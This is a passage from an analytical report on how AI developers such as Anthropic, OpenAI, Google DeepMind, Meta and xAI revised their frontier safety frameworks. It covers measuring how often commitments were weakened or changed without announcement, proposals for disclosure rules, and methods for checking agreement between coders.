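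The verb after "will" or "may" can matter as much as those words do. In February, xAI wrote that it "will explore" building tools to help people assess events. "Will" signals the strongest kind of promise, but xAI could keep this one by holding one meeting. "Will consider" also fits two levels of commitment, a high one for "will" and a low one for "consider".

The ladder can give the wrong result when a sentence grants an exception. In its February draft, xAI wrote that it "will allow" Grok to answer dangerous requests from some vetted users, such as safety auditors. In August, it wrote that it "may selectively allow" this. The verb dropped two rungs, but the policy became stricter on that point because xAI no longer promised to grant the exception. At the same time, xAI loosened the policy by adding large enterprise customers to the examples of users who might qualify. A coder therefore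 has to work out whether a sentence restricts the developer or gives it leeway before applying the ladder.

Vaguer wording is also hard to judge, because a vaguer rule can cover more. DeepMind's old threshold for biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could help "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making a mass-casualty event much more achievable. The new one applies to models that give "low to medium resourced actors" an advantage in "reference scenarios" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Stelling and colleagues count this as a loss of precision, and they are right that outsiders would find the new version harder to apply, since DeepMind does not describe the scenarios or put a number on "severe". But the new version also covers better-resourced attackers and is not limited to help with scientific protocols, so more models might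 meet it.

Precision is not one of Zhu's six dimensions, so a coder has to decide whether vagueness has raised or lowered the threshold. There is a good argument for treating it as a weakening, because a vague threshold leaves the developer to decide whether a model has crossed it, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to decide that it hasn't. But a single code hides that coverage and precision moved in opposite directions, so it would be better to record them separately.

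Replacing "will" with "may" should count as a weakening even if nobody outside the company could verify the original promise, because a "may" is very hard to break. Employees, auditors and regulators may be able to see what the public cannot, and California can now penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. The loss to the public is less clear. Someone without access to DeepMind's safety cases could not have known whether the company was updating them, and Stelling and colleagues add that a developer might improve its internal process while simplifying the public document. A separate note should therefore record whether outsiders could ever have checked the promise.

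### How often commitments weakened

Across the twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 80%), the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The table groups those three outcomes as "weakened", and its last column leaves out additions.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
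| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 74% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
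| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |

The weakened and strengthened columns add up to 307 because Zhu's tables differ by one row for DeepMind's version 3.0. The overall share is 75% with either count.

No single developer accounts for the result. Anthropic's two large revisions contribute 103 of the 230 weakenings, but the share is still 67% without them. The interval is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the 306 changes were independent. Changes within one revision often have a common cause, such as a decision to restructure the whole document. Weighting the twelve pairs equally gives an average share of about 69%.

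Excluding the 54 rows that Zhu flagged as mixed lowers the share of weakenings modestly, from 75% to 70% (177 of 252). Even if every mixed weakening counted as a strengthening, the share would be 58%. Excluding only the eight relocations leaves it at 75%.

The additions matter more, because the 75% leaves out all 173 commitments that developers added in these revisions, including 57 in Meta's version 2 and 26 in version 3.0 of the RSP. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 230 of 479 material changes, or 48%. That would be too generous, since a new sentence with "may" counts as an addition even though it binds the developer to almost nothing, and some of Naver's additions may have been in the full 2024 text, which Zhu could not obtain. Still, the 75% shows only that developers usually weakened the existing commitments they materially changed, not that frameworks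 as a whole became weaker.

Part of that pattern may come from how strong the original commitments were. A promise that says "will" already uses the strongest verb, so a revision can only keep that verb or weaken it. The developer can still strengthen the promise by widening its scope or lowering its threshold, but an ambitious first framework contains more that a revision could weaken than one that promised little. Zhu has no comparable set of documents from another industry to show what share is normal.

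His result also excludes seven of the nineteen pairs of consecutive labeled versions. Five of the seven are the RSP revisions for which Anthropic published redlines. Zhu separately traced one of those five, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakenings, one addition and no strengthenings.

In three pairs in the table, weakenings are not a majority of the changes. xAI's December 2025 revision made only four changes to existing commitments, too few to support much of a conclusion, and Meta's changes are split almost evenly between weakening and strengthening. DeepMind's version 3.1 is the clearest exception. It added "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It also raised the recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. One change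 weakened a commitment, replacing the statement that the framework "will be updated at least once a year" with one that it "will be reviewed".

Version 3.1 did not bring back everything that DeepMind had dropped seven months earlier. The "2x" benchmark is still missing, as are the words "can or" and the names of the councils. A tracker who compared version 3.1 only with the version before it would record a revision that mostly strengthened the framework. Comparing it with version 2.0 shows which of the earlier losses remained.

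## Checking changes against the developer's own account

After listing the material changes, a coder can compare each one with what the developer published about the revision. When Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework, for example, it announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds. In the same revision, it dropped the "2x" benchmark, the only number in its threshold for AI research. Someone who read only the announcement would know that the thresholds had changed, but probably wouldn't guess that Google DeepMind had removed that number.

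Zhu measures the silent revision rate, which is the share of material changes that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision.

### Forms of account and codes

The developer's account can include a changelog, version table or passage about the changes within the framework, as well as an announcement post and a redline the developer published. The coder reads all of them together, so a change the developer explained only in a blog post still counts as disclosed. Comments employees make in a personal capacity don't count.

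Zhu sorts the nineteen pairs of consecutive labeled versions into four groups by how the developer accounted for the changes. Five pairs, all from Anthropic, have a redline, which marks every textual difference. Six have an itemized account, which lists changes as separate entries, and four have a narrative account, which describes them in running prose. Zhu found no account for the remaining four, all from xAI.

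If an account exists, each material change gets one of three codes:

- **Announced:** someone who had read only the account would know that this commitment changed, and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the developer names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change.
- **Silent:** nothing in the account points to the change.

In its changelog for version 2, Meta wrote that the measure for its "high" threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which tells the reader exactly what the company loosened. Microsoft was less specific in its changelog of February 2026. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the new version requires a discussion at least every twelve. Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations",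 which tells the reader that the schedule changed but not that Microsoft halved the required frequency.

A change counts as "announced" even if the developer names only a group of commitments, as long as a reader could find the affected commitments from the description and the developer states the direction of the change correctly. A general statement about "refined processes" is too vague to count even as a partial announcement.

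There are two versions of the rate, because a partial announcement can count either way:

- Strict rate = (partially announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate suits a reader who has only the developer's account, while the lenient rate suits one who also has both versions of the framework and can use a vague changelog line as a hint about where to look.

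### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. This was the first time it had changed the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the company wanted to focus on safeguards against the most severe risks.

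OpenAI's account consists of a changelog of twelve numbered items at the back of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and an announcement post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI introduced the twelve items with "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete.

Zhu found 42 material changes in this revision. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives 24 of 42, or 57% (95% interval 42% to 71%). The lenient rate counts only the 10 that were not announced at all, which gives 24% (95% interval 13% to 39%). Both intervals are wide.

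#### The clause on competitors

Version 2 has a new section on what OpenAI may do if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it could adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

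Zhu codes this as an announced weakening and cites item 11 of the changelog, which would not justify the code by itself. In that item, OpenAI writes that it will "outline our approach for maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases such a system, and few readers would gather from "maintaining" that the requirements could fall. OpenAI is much plainer in the announcement post, where it writes that "we may adjust our requirements" and lists the conditions. The code is right because the coder reads both texts, but someone who read only the changelog could easily have missed the change.

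Critics noticed the change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes the sentence from the post along with several reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, objected to the same line. Neither the quoted sentence nor the reactions include OpenAI's conditions, which limit the clause considerably. Even so, the public could argue about the change because OpenAI had described it in plain words.

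#### The footnote on derived models

A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing model by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantizing it (compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely). OpenAI writes that if the original model was below the "High" threshold, the derived model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly.

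OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was stricter. It committed the company to running evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". The new rule is defensible for a compressed copy of a harmless model, which is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original, but harder to defend for fine-tuning, which can add skills. OpenAI does not mention the footnote in the changelog or the post, so Zhu codes the change as a silent weakening.

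Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed something similar within a day. Goldman and Kahn report that he criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that the work "wasn't strictly required".

Adler may have had a different passage in mind. In the beta, OpenAI promised to fine-tune versions of each model for a particular kind of misuse and test them to see the worst the model could do. In version 2, it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Item 6 of the changelog covers this subject, but says only that OpenAI will "consider a range of techniques" for drawing out a model's capabilities. Under Zhu's rules, this is at most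 a partial announcement of the change.

#### The promise of outside access

The beta lists three accountability measures in a row. Independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations, outside researchers and governments would continue to have access to test its models, and the company would hold safety drills, with at least one a year recommended.

In version 2, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on evaluating a model only if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It no longer promises access for governments. Zhu codes this weakening as silent. In the changelog, OpenAI says it is giving safety drills a lower priority but doesn't mention the changes to outside access or the audits, so a reader could reasonably conclude that only the drills had changed.

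#### Changes described in a misleading way

The three codes record whether a developer pointed out a change, but none of them marks a description as inaccurate or misleading. In item 2 of the changelog, OpenAI says it is dropping the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. Yet the beta's central rule allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards.

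OpenAI has a partial defense, because none of the beta's safety baselines depended on the line between "low" and "medium". The rule in effect banned releasing any model that still scored "high" after safeguards. But version 2 replaced that score with a judgment about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Someone who read only as far as item 2 would think the change was minor cleanup. Item 9 covers part of this, since OpenAI there calls its old method of retesting the safeguarded model "flawed".

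Press coverage can overstate a change. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, but had previously refused to release anything above "medium". The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allowed it to release a model that was "high" before safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to "medium". A tracker therefore needs the old text to check news reports as well as the developer's account.

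### Eight revisions compared

Zhu coded eight revisions that came with an itemized or narrative account. The items in the table are the separate entries he counted in each account, and a narrative account can contain a few of them.

| Revision | Form | Items | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemized | 11 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
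| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemized | 12 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemized | 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemized | 7 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemized | 6 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 3 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
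| All eight | | | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Of the 392 material changes, 252 count as silent on the strict reading (64%, 95% interval 59% to 69%) and 118 on the lenient one (30%, 95% interval 26% to 35%). Giving each revision equal weight changes these shares only slightly, to 66% and 31%. Roughly a third of the changes fall under each code, so whether developers make most of their changes silently or only a minority depends almost entirely on whether partial announcements count as silent.

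The totals exclude xAI because it publishes no account of its changes, so it has no rate. This exclusion favors the least informative developer. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the rates would rise to about 71% and 43%. A tracker that compares companies should therefore label such developers "no account" and rank them last, instead of leaving the cell blank.

#### Lists and narratives

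There is only weak evidence that itemized lists of changes leave out less than narrative blog posts. On the strict reading, 70% of changes are silent in the narrative revisions and 61% in the itemized ones. Changes within one revision are not independent, so Zhu used a permutation test that treats each revision as a unit. There are 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as narrative, and about one in eight of these groupings produces a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.13), so Zhu rightly makes little of the difference. On the lenient reading, the two forms are almost level, at 32% and 29%.

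Zhu puts more weight on the number of items in a revision. Revisions with more items tend to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be an exact reversal). The correlation between the strict rate and the account's length in words is only −0.24. For instance, Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, yet two-thirds of the changes still count as silent on the strict reading.

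A list plausibly works better the more finely the developer divides it, but these figures do not establish that. With only eight revisions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in size to pass the usual 5% test. The correlation also shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. He contrasts Microsoft's six items for 21 changes with OpenAI's twelve for 42, yet both companies published one item for every 3.5 changes. OpenAI's strict rate was still much lower, at 57% against Microsoft's 86%. This suggests the difference came more from what the companies wrote in each item than from how many items they published.

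#### The redlined pair

Zhu also traced a revision that came with a redline, Anthropic's April 2026 update of the RSP from version 3.0 to 3.1. He followed 61 commitments and found only five material changes. Anthropic also described the revision in its version history and in a changelog inside the document, so readers can compare all three accounts directly.

The redline marks all five changes, so Zhu gives the revision a strict rate of silent changes of zero. Based on the two prose accounts alone, two of the five would count as silent on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading. One of the two concerns how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which Anthropic mentions in the changelog without giving the direction of the change. The other concerns which models Anthropic compares with an internal model when it decides whether a Risk Report must cover that internal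 model. Anthropic does not mention this change in either prose account.

The zero results partly from the definitions, since a redline contains every edit. But Zhu's rule for "announced" also requires the reader to learn the direction of a change, and he acknowledges that Anthropic never stated it for these two. If he applied that rule to the redline too, the strict rate would be 40%. A redline does give readers both wordings, so they can work out the direction themselves, which they can't do from a vague changelog entry.

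Anthropic also chose which revisions to redline, and it did not redline its largest one. Five changes are easy to report in any form, but a redline of a framework that the developer has completely rewritten may show little more than all the old text deleted and all the new text added. This pair shows that a redline can catch what a changelog omits, but it is much too small to show how well redlines would work for a major revision.

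### Whether developers hide weakenings

Zhu found that developers disclosed strengthenings more often than weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187, including removals and relocations) were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), with p = 0.022. New commitments fell in between, at 62%.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading. Developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely unmentioned, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Zhu reports the lenient comparison in an appendix and gives only the strict one in the abstract.

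The two results are consistent once partial announcements are counted separately. Developers partially announced 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings, and fully announced 30% of weakenings and 48% of strengthenings. They were about equally likely to omit a weakening or a strengthening. When they mentioned a change, they were more likely to state its direction if it was a strengthening. It is therefore more accurate to say that developers describe weakenings more vaguely than to say that they hide them.

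Vagueness still matters to a reader who has only the account, but the evidence for this is weaker than the p-value of 0.022 suggests. The result depends on how changes are divided between announced and partially announced, the distinction on which Zhu's coders disagreed most. The test also treats every change as independent, which Zhu warns against when comparing lists with narratives. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but a sign test on the revisions gives p = 0.07, and several of those comparisons involve only two or four strengthenings.

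Google DeepMind accounts for much of the gap. It fully announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its two revisions but none of the 23 weakenings. For the other five companies, the strict figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. The first is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term from her study of the *Challenger* disaster, in which information gets lost because of how an organization divides its work. On this account, the staff who write a changelog think in themes and lose track of the individual promises that changed under each one. The second is decoupling, in which an organization shows outsiders a reassuring formal structure but acts differently behind it. Such an organization would mention the commitments it adds but not those it loosens. Zhu thinks the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits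 decoupling better.

The data don't support that inference. A company trying to hide weakenings would be expected to omit them more often, and these companies did not. Zhu also allows for a simpler explanation, that the writers may just be championing their new instruments. A strengthening is often a new procedure that somebody built and can describe in a sentence. Weakenings often come in large numbers from one decision, such as making the safeguard requirements less prescriptive, and the writer describes the decision instead of each promise it affected. The rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Zhu states that silence is evidence about what outsiders can see and does not imply a motive.

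### How far to trust the rate

Like the count of weakenings, the rate of silent changes depends on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer makes two changes and announces only one, so the rate is 50%. If a second coder counts the unannounced change as three separate changes, three of the four are silent and the rate is 75%, although the documents are the same. Splitting the announced change would lower the rate instead.

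To see how much this matters, Zhu grouped the 392 changes by framework section, which gave 170 units. A section counted as announced if the developer announced any change in it, a rule that favors developers. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58%. So "about half to two-thirds" describes the strict result more fairly than 64% alone.

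The coding itself has changed the lenient rate even more. The rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the rows on which his coders disagreed, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Most of the recoded changes went from silent to partially announced, which doesn't affect the strict rate.

The rate also gives every change equal weight, so Microsoft's slower schedule for discussing its framework counts as much as OpenAI's clause on competitors. A developer could get a good score by listing dozens of small edits and leaving out the one important change. The rate is best used to identify changes that need a closer look, and the list of silent changes behind it is more informative than the percentage.

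Zhu has no figure from another industry to compare with the 64%, or with the share of weakenings. Companies that revise a long policy may routinely summarize the main points and skip the rest. Even if they do, the accounts leave out too much to be a good substitute for comparing the texts.

### The effect of SB 53

Zhu found that the silent revision rate rose after California's duty to justify material modifications took effect on January 1, 2026. It should have fallen if the duty had made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before that date (92 of 153 changes) and 67% for the five they completed afterward (160 of 239). The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%.

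This comparison provides very little evidence about the law's effect. The two groups contain different companies, and Meta and Microsoft, which have the highest lenient rates, appear only in the later one. The law also doesn't require a list of changes. Zhu makes no causal claim and says only that the duty did not coincide with a reduction in silence.

The comparison may also use the wrong documents. Anthropic complies with SB 53, the California law, through a separate compliance framework instead of the RSP. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also identifies itself as the company's framework under the law and describes the Preparedness Framework as a separate, overlapping document. Removing version 3.0 of the RSP from the later group leaves the strict rate at 67%, so its inclusion alone does not explain the result. A fair test of the law would compare successive versions of the compliance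 documents, but there are few of these so far.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a legal "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. His main argument is that a justification does not replace a list, because a company can explain at length why it revised its framework without telling anyone which promises it changed. An outside auditor who works from the current text would then check the company against the weakened promise.

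The proposal has some practical advantages. Staff who edit a framework already know what they changed, so listing the changes should take them far less work than it takes an outsider to reconstruct them. Anthropic has published redlines, so publishing the differences is feasible. Regulators could also check the lists, and Zhu notes that the EU's AI Office already receives the updates it would need to calculate the rate itself.

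The hardest objection to requiring developers to list material changes is that they would still decide what counts as material, as they already do under SB 53, unless the law also defined the term. Zhu's six dimensions could be a starting point for a definition, but even coders with a detailed codebook disagree about some cases. A company would also have to say which of its own edits weaken its commitments, and it would have a strong incentive to call borderline ones clarifications.

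Readers could easily overlook important changes in a long list, and Meta's version 2 would have needed 81 entries, 57 of them for new commitments. The duty to list changes might also discourage companies from revising a framework, or from making promises so precise that any change would need an entry. Some of this work is still voluntary, as Adler indicated when he said OpenAI's update "wasn't strictly required." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, told Goldman and Kahn that it is useful for companies to share their thinking openly, though she worried about them shifting their standards.

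Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". This fits poorly with his own proposal, because a redline does not show the direction of a change or separate material edits from trivial ones. He recognizes the risk that companies would publish redlines that mark every edit without identifying the material ones.

A more modest rule would avoid most of these difficulties by requiring developers to keep every old version online and to publish a redline with each revision, along with a short list of the changes they consider material. The redline would include every edit, so a company could not leave one out by judging it immaterial. The list would put the company's view on record, and outsiders could compare it with the redline and ask about anything missing. For a complete rewrite, where a redline is hard to read, a table matching old commitments to new ones would work better.

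OpenAI's next revision will be a good occasion to try this. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, may have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A tracker should look first at what replaces that requirement, and then at whether OpenAI discloses the change. Since OpenAI treats its other framework as the one SB 53 covers, it may regard explaining the rewrite as voluntary, as it was in 2025.

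## Agreement between human coders

The counts of weakened and silent changes depend on a coder's judgment about whether each change was material, whether it weakened a commitment, and whether the developer announced it. If a second coder using the same codebook would often have decided differently, the counts reflect the first coder's judgment as much as the content of the documents. Researchers usually check for this by measuring how often independent coders agree.

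### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently different coders get the same result from the same text and rules. Validity is how well that result captures what the researcher set out to measure, such as whether a developer now promises less than before.

Coders can agree with each other and all be wrong. If a codebook told them to record a weakening whenever "will" became "may", they would rarely disagree, but they would all misread xAI's exception for vetted users, where the weaker verb made the policy stricter. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a study of how people and language models classify political texts, describes a tension between agreement and accuracy. Mechanical rules, such as counting a keyword, are easy to repeat but usually miss part of the concept. Rules that leave more to the reader's judgment capture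 the concept better, but readers then disagree more.

Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a developer's commitments as a weakening. This rule probably increases agreement because coders don't have to weigh the gain against the loss, but their agreement isn't evidence that the developer promises less overall.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which the coders gave the same code. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Two people who tossed coins to decide whether each change was material would agree on about half of them. Two common measures correct for this:

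- Cohen's kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)
- Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

"Expected" means what chance would produce, given how often the coders used each code. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when the coders agree less than chance would predict.

Cohen's kappa compares two coders and estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each code. Krippendorff's alpha estimates it from all the coders' codes pooled together, so it works with any number of coders. Alpha can also handle missing codes and, on an ordered scale, count small disagreements less than large ones. With two coders and unordered codes, kappa and alpha are usually similar.

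*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's thresholds, under which an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable, values from 0.667 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. These thresholds are conventions, so anyone tracking commitments should choose a minimum alpha before seeing the results.

### When nearly every change is material

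Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 changes is material and agree on 90. Their alpha could still be high or very low, depending on how often they use each code.

| Distribution of codes | Both say material | Both say not material | Disagree | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 0 | 10 | 9.5% | −0.05 |

In the even case, each coder calls 50 changes material. In the lopsided case, each calls 95 changes material and five not material, but the coders have none of those five in common.

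The expected disagreement is how often two codes drawn at random from the pooled 200 would differ. With 100 of each code, they would differ about half the time. The coders disagreed on only 10% of the changes, a fifth of what chance would produce, so alpha is about 0.80. With 190 "material" codes and 10 "not material" codes, two random draws would differ only about 9.5% of the time (2 × 190/200 × 10/199). The same 10% disagreement is slightly more than chance would produce, so alpha falls just below zero.

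In real data also, two labels can have similar percent agreement but very different alphas. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students, each coded 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, answering one yes-or-no question per study. They agreed on 88% of codes when identifying texts about fiscal policy and 90% when identifying texts about commercial issues. Alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy but only 0.37 for commercial issues, a label that applied to fewer than 14% of the texts.

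A score below zero is reasonable for the lopsided coders, even though they agree on 90 changes out of 100. They never agreed that a change was non-material, so their codes don't show that they can tell the two kinds apart. How much this matters depends on how the codes are used. The overall share of material changes looks secure, since both coders would report 95%, but either coder's list of the five non-material changes would be useless because the other coder would reject all of them.

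Alpha is also unstable when one code is rare. If the lopsided coders had shared one of their five exceptions, raw agreement would rise from 90% to 92%, but alpha would jump from −0.05 to 0.16. A tracker should therefore publish raw agreement, alpha and the full table of who coded what.

Alpha also depends on which passages the second coder receives. About two-thirds of the 710 rows in Zhu's study are material changes, and most of the others are commitments that the developer kept. A second coder who receives a sample of all the rows will use both codes often. A coder who receives only the passages already marked as changed will call nearly all of them material, and alpha may be much lower even if the coder is just as careful. This happened in Zhu's study when language models re-coded 249 disputed rows. They matched his materiality codes on 93% of the rows, but alpha was only 0.43 because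 about 93% of the rows were material.

### A sound procedure

#### Training and a frozen codebook

Coders should first practice on calibration cases, which are passages with agreed codes and reasons. They then try the codebook on a small pilot sample, discuss their disagreements and clarify the rules. After that, the researcher freezes the codebook, and the coders start on passages they have not discussed.

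Clearer rules can improve agreement a lot. In the least reliable tasks, Nakamura and colleagues' codebook left much to the coders' judgment. One of these tasks was identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics. After they added clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include or exclude, and guidance on mixed cases, alpha for that task rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity, since the same three people coded the same texts again.

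The eleven calibration cases Zhu compiled are a useful start but unbalanced. Ten are weakenings or removals, one is an immaterial renumbering, and none is a strengthening, so a coder trained on them gets plenty of practice at spotting losses and almost none at recognizing when nothing was lost. One case also repeats the doubtful reading of DeepMind's named councils, and teaching every coder that reading would raise agreement but lower validity. A better set would include strengthenings and near misses, and the tracker would exclude all the calibration cases from the reliability sample.

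Freezing the codebook prevents researchers from changing a rule after they see how it affects the result. Zhu froze his after six questions came up in the first pass, so the final rules partly reflect the material he was coding. That is acceptable for a pilot, but the cleanest test of the finished codebook would be to apply it to a revision that nobody had coded before.

#### Independent and blind coding

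Coders should not see each other's answers and, where possible, should not know which company wrote a passage or which version came first. A coder who expects a company to backslide may read an ambiguous edit as a weakening, and one who has worked with the company may read it as a strengthening. For example, SaferAI, the organization behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, helped write G42's framework and later scored it, as the study discloses.

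Hiding which version is newer is fairly easy when both contain the commitment. The coder sees passages A and B in random order and decides which one requires more of the developer. The tracker then looks up which was newer and converts the answer to "strengthened" or "weakened". *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which used language models as coders, shows how to limit other clues. It gave its coders shuffled items with only an identifier, a description and the source that would settle the question.

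Blinding has limits because company-specific terms identify the developer. "ASL" (AI Safety Level) points to Anthropic, and "CCL" (critical capability level) points to Google DeepMind. Replacing these terms with neutral ones helps, but anyone who knows the field may still recognize the policy's structure. Dates and model names can reveal which version came first. Masking can also hide the change under study, for example when the developer has removed a committee's name. A coder judging whether the developer announced a change has to read the announcement, which identifies both the company and the newer version.

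#### Adjudication and release

The tracker should calculate agreement before anyone discusses the disputed codes. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond to pushy users, agreement among the human coders was 0.46 before adjudication and 0.79 afterward. The higher figure was measured after the coders had settled some of their differences, so it is weak evidence of how a new coder would apply the same rules.

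Ideally, the adjudicator has no stake in the result. Zhu designed the codebook, held the hypothesis and adjudicated the disputes, and he acknowledges that independence from the hypothesis remains untested. A fixed rule for cases that stay contested would reduce the adjudicator's discretion. If overstating losses is a concern, the rule could be to record no material change unless the coders can agree on one. This would bias the count downward, but readers would know the direction of the bias.

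Finally, the tracker should release the disputed rows with every coder's original code. Zhu does this well. His data include the codes from each stage and show, for each of the 249 disputed rows, whether the blind re-coding matched his code, differed and was rejected, or differed and was adopted. A reader who distrusts one of his decisions can change it and recalculate the results.

### What projects report

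Neither of the two studies of framework revisions measured agreement between independent human coders. Zhu was the only human coder in his study, which he calls its most consequential limitation, and his reliability checks all used language models. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, one researcher initially scored three of the four parts of the assessment, and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed every score, and the team iterated "until disagreements were minimal". The reviewers probably caught many mistakes, but they were checking existing scores, and it is easier to agree with a score than to reach the same one independently. The study gives no agreement coefficient, but it publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can dispute individual judgments.

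Better evidence on human agreement comes from related work. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025) scored 16 companies' public conduct against their promises to the US government. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, 2025) scored how much detail developers and outside researchers gave about tests for problems such as bias and environmental impact. Poudyal (*Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, 2026) applied the written policies of 20 Australian universities to 15 hypothetical cases of students using AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, 2026) coded 26 insurance products and exclusions by the AI risks they cover.

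| Study | Human coding | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Initial scorers, then two reviewers | Not reported | Not reported |
| Zhu | The author only | None to measure | None to measure |
| Wang and colleagues | Two people scored all 480 items | 75.6% | Not reported with the scoring |
| Reuel and colleagues | Pairs drawn from 16 people scored 390 items | 85.4% | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
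| Poudyal | A second person coded 75 of 300 items | 57.3% | Kappa 0.40 |
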